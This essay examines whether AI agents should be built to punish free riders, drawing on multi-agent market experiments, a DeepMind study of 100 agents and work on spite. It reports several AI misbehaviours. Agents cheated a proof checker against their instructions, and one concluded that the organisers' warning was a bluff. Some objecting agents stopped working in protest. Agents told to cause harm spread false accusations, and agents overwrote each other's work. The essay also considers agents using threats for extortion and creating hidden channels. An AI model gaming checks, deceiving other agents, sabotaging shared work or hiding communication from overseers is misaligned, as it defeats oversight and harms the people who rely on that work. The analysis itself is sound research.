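|---|---|---|---|
| A mediator can carry out trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
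| Agents can drop and add trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| An outside regulator fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Agents can file complaints for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents can pay to fine others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The trading agents gained least when they could fine each other, little more than half of what they gained by talking alone. An agent could anonymously spend 1 unit to take 3 from any other agent, and everyone then saw an announcement of the fine. Ng and Shen say that the agents left punishing to others, as the theory of second-order free riders predicts.

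That explanation doesn't fit the first 50 rounds. If nobody had punished, the market with fines should have done about as well as the one without them, but it was already far behind before any of the cheating programs arrived. For fines to account for the whole gap, each agent would have had to spend about two units every three rounds on punishing, which would mean agents weren't leaving punishment to others. The risk of an anonymous fine may also have discouraged agents from trading. Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, so part of the difference could be chance.

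Once the cheats arrived, gains fell slightly more with fines (15 per cent) than without (11 per cent). Fines had little chance to help because the cheats followed a fixed program and couldn't learn from them. The only useful response to such opponents is to avoid them. This may be why traders who could change partners did almost as well with 16 cheats as with none, although they could also see reputation scores. The result supports withholding cooperation from agents that won't change, but provides little evidence on whether fines would reform agents that can learn.

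False accusations can exploit agents' tendency to avoid suspected cheats. Ng and Shen later replaced the fixed cheats in the mediated market with language-model agents instructed to do damage. In the most harmful version, these agents mentioned a real trade and claimed that the partner was secretly giving someone else better terms. Traders could verify the trade but not the claim. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5 per cent in rounds 51 to 100, and their gains over the whole run fell by 13.3 per cent. However, the first version of the attack had raised gains by 14 per cent, so single runs are a poor guide to effects of this size.

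### A hundred agents without the power to punish

In one version of the market, agents could pay to fine a cheat. Agents in a DeepMind case study that appeared around the start of September 2026 could not impose penalties, but some tried to enforce the rules anyway. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. They had a public message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect and reject any attempt.

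After the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a way to get false proofs accepted. Others copied the method from the library, and within 27 minutes they had claimed all the remaining problems. Nine per cent of the agents cheated readily, 5 per cent cheated after hesitating, 24 per cent objected, and 62 per cent never noticed. Almost two thirds of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating opposed it, though nobody had asked them to report or prevent it.

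Their responses varied. One agent, prover-beta, examined the library after losing a difficult problem to another agent. It warned others privately, filed complaints demanding disqualifications and stopped working in protest. Another, prover-rho, confirmed that the method worked but didn't use it. It posted a public warning, reported the flaw and left. Others asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems, or proposed better ways to check proofs.

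None of this stopped the cheating. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the agents could not remove a false proof, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. They could send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read them during the run.

The boycott was a form of withheld cooperation, and it probably helped the cheats. Each problem went to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, so an agent that stopped working left more problems for the others, including the cheats. Prover-beta could not direct its protest at only the agents it objected to, just as someone who stops contributing to a public good cannot choose which members are affected.

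The warnings resembled the disapproval points in the experiment by Sparks and colleagues, which lost their effect once people learned that the points had no consequences. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent saw others cheat unpunished, concluded that the organisers' warning "now appears to be a bluff", and then cheated too.

The objectors may have acted out of self-interest rather than for the good of the group. Each false proof took a problem away from the honest agents, so the objectors stood to gain if the organisers reopened the problems. They were also enforcing a rule from their instructions rather than one they had worked out themselves. At least one objector, prover-phi, guessed that the organisers were testing the agents' honesty, which may have affected its behaviour.

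The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. But these agents gave up little by complaining, and the study doesn't show whether they would have given up their own credit to fine a cheat. DeepMind's researchers recommend adding graduated sanctions, but deciding which agents to punish might have been hard, since some of those that cheated also reported the flaw and suggested a fix.

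## Arguments for and against building agents that punish

If the DeepMind agents that objected to cheating had been able to punish it, they might have deterred it. They might also have punished honest agents by mistake, or spent the run fighting the cheaters instead of solving problems.

### What an agent loses if it never retaliates

In an ultimatum game over 100 units, the first agent can offer 1 unit if everyone knows that the second cares only about its own payoff. If everyone knows that the second rejects anything below 40, the first does best to offer 40. The second agent therefore gains 39 units by being ready to punish low offers, and it gives up nothing as long as others believe it will punish them.

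Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) want less spite in AI systems, but in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, they acknowledge that competitors may offer worse deals to a system that seems less spiteful. They also want agents to sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour. The experiments in which people exploited artificial partners give builders another reason to worry about agents that never respond to exploitation.

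But between two players, an agent can get much of this protection by withholding cooperation, and it gives up less of its own payoff than it would by punishing. The argument for costly punishment is therefore strongest in large groups that share one public good.

Macé and colleagues expect the problem of worse deals to be small, because competitors may not know an agent's preferences or may have settled on a way of bargaining before they meet it. The same reasons weaken deterrence as an argument for punishment. Competitors who can't tell how an agent will react won't behave better just because it is ready to punish them.

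Developers could reduce this uncertainty by telling others what to expect. Forethought, in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, asks AI companies to publish the character they give their models and to make it as verifiable as possible. Its proposal concerns drives to benefit society, but a company could publish its agent's rules for retaliation in the same way. Others could then avoid fines without first being fined, but they would also know exactly how badly they could behave before the agent retaliated.

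### Paying agents that threaten to defect

An agent that rewards cooperation instead of punishing defection has a different weakness, because rewarding others for contributing gives them a reason to threaten not to contribute.

In the four-player public goods game, a full contribution by one player brings each of the others 8 tokens but leaves the contributor 12 tokens worse off than free riding would. At a leverage of 3, an agent can make up a free rider's loss from contributing by paying 4 tokens, which leaves the agent 4 tokens better off. But the agent gains from any payment below 8, so the free rider can demand nearly twice as much. A player who would have contributed anyway can make the same demand by pretending to be a free rider.

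This threat is easier to believe than a threat to fine, because fining costs the punisher something, while a player who stops contributing saves 12 tokens. Something similar seems to have happened in Chelărescu's version of Cleanup, where the apple picker kept paying at a loss because the cleaner stopped working whenever the payments fell.

The agent could set a fixed price of slightly more than 4 tokens and refuse to bargain. But if a free rider demands 7, the agent gives up by refusing the 1 token it would still have gained by paying. An agent that uses only rewards must therefore also be willing to accept a loss to resist exploitation, though it doesn't need to harm anyone.

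### Punishing to deter and punishing for its own sake

An agent punishes instrumentally if it does so only because it expects a benefit later, such as less defection. It punishes intrinsically if it values the offender's loss in itself. Suppose an agent can spend 1 unit to take L units from an offender. It expects a future benefit of B, and it values each unit the offender loses as much as v units of its own payoff. It punishes if

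B + vL > 1

A purely instrumental punisher has a v of zero, so it punishes only if B exceeds 1. If L is 3 and v is above one third, the agent punishes even when it expects no benefit. In this simple model it also has no reason to stop, because each further unit taken from the offender is worth as much to it as the last.

Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. The definition covers agents that want to harm everyone or a particular group, and vengeful agents, which want to harm only those they think have wronged them or broken a norm. A vengeful agent is hard to recognise because it usually punishes the same offenders as an agent that punishes to deter.

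To test whether an agent punishes only to deter, experimenters could offer it a fine that nobody, including the target, would ever notice, so it could not change anyone's behaviour. They could also let the agent choose between a fine and an equally easy way of making the offence impossible. An agent that punishes only to deter should refuse the secret fine and prefer prevention. Imposing the secret fine would not prove that an agent wants to hurt anyone, though, since it might be following a fixed rule. Macé and colleagues say that researchers need better tests, and suggest examining the reasoning behind an agent's punishments as well.

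A desire to punish makes an agent's threats believable, as it does for people who punish because an offender deserves it. But a builder can get much of the same effect with a fixed rule that others can check. Unlike a desire to punish, such a rule can set a maximum fine and specify when punishment ends.

### How training could produce spite

An agent could become spiteful without anyone intending it. One way this could happen is through the effect of spite on others, which the game of Chicken illustrates. Two drivers head towards each other. In Clifton's version, both get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 10.

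A driver who values the other's losses at more than about 0.82 of its own gains prefers to drive straight, whatever the other does. Anyone who knows this will swerve, so the spiteful driver gains 1. If ordinary drivers can recognise spiteful ones, and swerve when they meet each other, spiteful drivers score higher on average than ordinary ones until they make up a tenth of the population. Training that favours high scores could therefore favour spite, even though two spiteful drivers always crash.

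Spite can also benefit an agent without changing anyone's behaviour. If developers train a group of agents together and keep only the highest scorer, an agent can win by lowering the others' scores. People behaved similarly in Paál and Bereczkei's experiment, where prizes depended on rank.

Agents might also learn spite from people. An agent trained to imitate someone who retaliates without benefiting from it may come to value retaliation. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jackson and others, which found evidence that people don't consciously consider deterrence when they decide how to take revenge. Human negotiators also often overestimate how much one side's gain must come at the other's expense, so an agent that copies them could learn to treat partners as rivals.

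Finally, training may fail to correct punishments that are too harsh. Suppose two agents learn to cooperate because each threatens to defect for ever after a single defection. Since neither defects, neither carries out the threat, and nothing in training shows that it is excessive. The agents may first carry it out after deployment, when one of them makes a mistake. Training could also favour a taste for punishing defectors because such a taste is easier to learn than working out when punishment is useful.

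The bonuses and built-in envy that led reinforcement learners to punish add to this concern. Both reward an agent for fining another even if the other never changes its behavior, so a builder who uses them to get useful punishment may also train the agent to value punishment for its own sake.

As precautions, Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents by their own scores instead of their rank, replacing games in which one side can gain only at the other's expense, and removing vengeful examples from the human data. Developers could also search for situations that provoke an agent into conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour there. These changes would have to leave the agent able to deter others.

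Macé and colleagues think keeping spite out of an agent could matter most when the agent's goals have already gone wrong, but it is uncertain whether this would work in that case. If habits formed early in training shape an agent's final goals, developers have to predict which habits will form and last. Otherwise, they have to rely on the training objective and on the agent applying it as intended in new situations. Macé and colleagues think trying to keep spite out is worthwhile because agents tend to protect their preferences, so the effect could last.

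A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests that spiteful AI systems may also show other malevolent traits, because these traits are strongly correlated in people. This is a guess based on human psychology, but tests for spite could easily include the other traits.

### Spite and destructive threats

Spite makes it harder to settle a dispute peacefully. Clifton describes two countries that both want a territory and would both be harmed by fighting over it. Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning, and a fight does 10 worth of damage to each. Each can then expect 40 from fighting, so any division that gives each more than 40 is better for both than a fight.

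Now suppose that each side values the other's losses at half the rate of its own gains. A fight is less bad for each side because it also hurts the opponent, so each now insists on at least 46.7 units. If only one side is spiteful, it may get a better deal. If both are, the range of acceptable divisions shrinks from 20 units to less than 7.

The danger increases when the two sides misjudge their chances. If two sides without spite each believe they have a 55 per cent chance of winning, each insists on at least 45, so they can still agree. Spiteful sides with the same beliefs each insist on at least 51.7, so no division satisfies both and they fight. Macé and colleagues add that spite could keep AI systems with good goals from forming alliances to deter others.

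Even without spite, an agent that can punish free riding can use the same power for extortion. It can threaten to fine others unless they hand over their earnings, instead of unless they contribute. Clifton lists extortion among the potentially disastrous failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. Carrying out such a threat harms both the target and the extortioner, which may also face retaliation or legal action. This gives the extortioner a reason to hold back, but a target that doubts the threat may still refuse to comply.

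Agents and their builders may also rush to commit to threats before their rivals do. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists commitment problems among seven factors that can lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion between AI systems.

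Clifton thinks transparency can both help prevent dangerous commitments and encourage them. Close monitoring can reveal a commitment while it is still being prepared, but agents have more reason to make one if others can see it. Publishing an agent's rules for retaliation therefore carries some risk, especially if other builders respond by publishing harsher ones.

### When half of those punished are innocent

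Even an agent with good motives will punish the wrong party if it misreads what others do. Suppose that 95 per cent of acts are cooperative, and that the agent detects 90 per cent of defections and mistakes 5 per cent of cooperative acts for defections. In 10,000 acts, it punishes 450 of the 500 defections and 475 of the 9,500 cooperative acts, so about 51 per cent of its punishments are for cooperative acts.

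The share depends heavily on how common defection is.

| Acts that are defections | Correctly punished, per 10,000 acts | Wrongly punished, per 10,000 acts | Share of the punished who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |

As punishment deters more defection, innocent agents make up a larger share of those punished. An agent that seemed accurate when tested among defectors could therefore punish mostly innocent agents once the population cooperates. If 5 per cent of acts are defections, an agent that misreads 1 cooperative act in 20 would have to reduce that to about 1 in 200 for innocent agents to make up only a tenth of those it punishes.

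Supporters of punishment can reply that fines still deter in these conditions. A defector has a 90 per cent chance of a fine and a cooperator only 5 per cent, so defecting raises the chance by 85 percentage points. In the public goods game, a fine of 14.1 tokens instead of 12 therefore cancels the gain from free riding. At a leverage of 3, wrongful fines would cost the group about 0.9 tokens per player each round, including what the punishers spend. Cooperation earns each player 11.4 tokens if 95 per cent contribute. Fines may therefore be worth having where cooperation would collapse without them, even if half of those fined are innocent, but the mistakes are much harder to justify where most agents would cooperate anyway.

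This calculation assumes that each suspected offence brings only one fine. If three copies of the same model see the same misleading evidence, they are likely to make the same mistake and may each impose the full fine. The innocent agent then loses about 42 tokens, more than the 32 it could earn in a fully cooperative round.

Copies are also poor at checking each other. Requiring two observers to agree before punishing cuts the share of innocent agents among the punished from 51 to about 6 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but leaves it at 51 per cent if the second always repeats the first one's mistakes. All 100 agents in the DeepMind study ran the same model, as Kumari reports, yet some cheated while others tried to stop them. But different behaviour doesn't guarantee independent errors, so builders should measure how often two copies misread the same act before relying on one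 to check the other.

Mistaken punishment also does more harm if the target fights back. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes a conflict between a coordinating agent and a defector in a shared simulation project. The coordinator wrote a program to reverse the defector's changes, and the defector wrote one to reverse everyone else's. Their programs to alter each other's work became increasingly elaborate, while an agent serving as auditor recorded the changes and held back the results that depended on them. The coordinator was trying to protect the project rather than penalize the defector, but the dispute still blocked part of the work, and would have done so even if the coordinator had been wrong about the defector.

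### Milder and more accountable sanctions

Builders have several options between ignoring free riders and letting every agent punish as it sees fit. These options differ in the resources they require, how they affect an innocent agent and who can correct a mistake.

| Sanction | Cost to those enforcing it | Effect of a mistake | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped fine | The price of each fine | One limited loss | The punisher, or nobody |
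| Temporary exclusion | Little, unless they need the excluded agent | Lost earnings until readmission | The group |
| Report to a person | Little for agents, much for the reviewer | A delay, if nobody acts before the review | The reviewer |
| Central body | A regular levy | One sanction, but the same error may affect many agents | Whoever oversees the body |

In a group, the cap on fines has to apply to the total that one offender can lose, because the three copies show that capping each agent's fines isn't enough. Fines can also start small and increase with repeated offences. If a few agents always defect, the rest never do, and misreadings are independent, 51 per cent of those accused once are innocent, but only about 6 per cent of those accused twice in a row and 0.3 per cent of those accused three times. The heaviest fines then fall almost entirely on real defectors. This fails if an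 innocent agent keeps doing something that looks like defection. Small first fines may also be too weak to deter. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, weak, expensive fines were worse than none.

Fining an artificial agent may not be possible. *What is punishment for an AI agent* (2026) points out that agents would first need money of their own and a lasting identity, which builders may not want to give them. An agent that can return under a new name has little reason to avoid a fine.

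Exclusion doesn't require money, but it isn't necessarily milder than a fine. A player shut out of the public goods game keeps 20 tokens a round instead of earning 32, so ten rounds of exclusion cost as much as ten fines of 12 tokens. Setting a date for readmission limits the damage from mistakes. Exclusion has no effect on an agent that would rather stay out, and a group can't use it when nobody can be kept from receiving the good.

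Agents could go further and cut off a rule breaker's tools or computing power. This would stop even an agent that doesn't respond to incentives, such as the programmed cheats in Ng and Shen's market. But it would also give agents a powerful means of extortion, and a wrongly accused agent might be unable to appeal. A short suspension that ends automatically unless a person confirms it would reduce both risks.

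Reporting to a person leaves the decision with someone who can examine the evidence and answer for the result. But someone has to read the reports, which nobody did during the DeepMind run. With the error rates used above, 10,000 acts produce 925 reports, and a reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need 77 hours. Agents can break rules much faster than a person can review the reports. A reviewer could start with repeated or especially serious accusations, and agents could use only short, reversible measures until their reports were reviewed.

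A central sanctioning body removes the temptation to leave punishment to others, and it can apply one standard of evidence and hear appeals. But its members pay for it even when nobody defects, as people did under pool punishment, and whoever controls it can abuse it. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, DeepMind's researchers recommend combining graduated sanctions with collective-choice rules, which people subject to the rules help to make. The Next Web traces these ideas to Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. The agents in the study had no such institutions, so it didn't test whether they would work.

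The researchers also advise against cutting off agents' communication to prevent cheating. The agents that exposed the false proofs used the same channels as the agents that spread them, and the researchers expect agents without an official channel to create hidden ones. They recommend channels that people can monitor and audit. Records from these channels would also let a sanctioning body, or the person overseeing it, check an accusation before anyone is punished.
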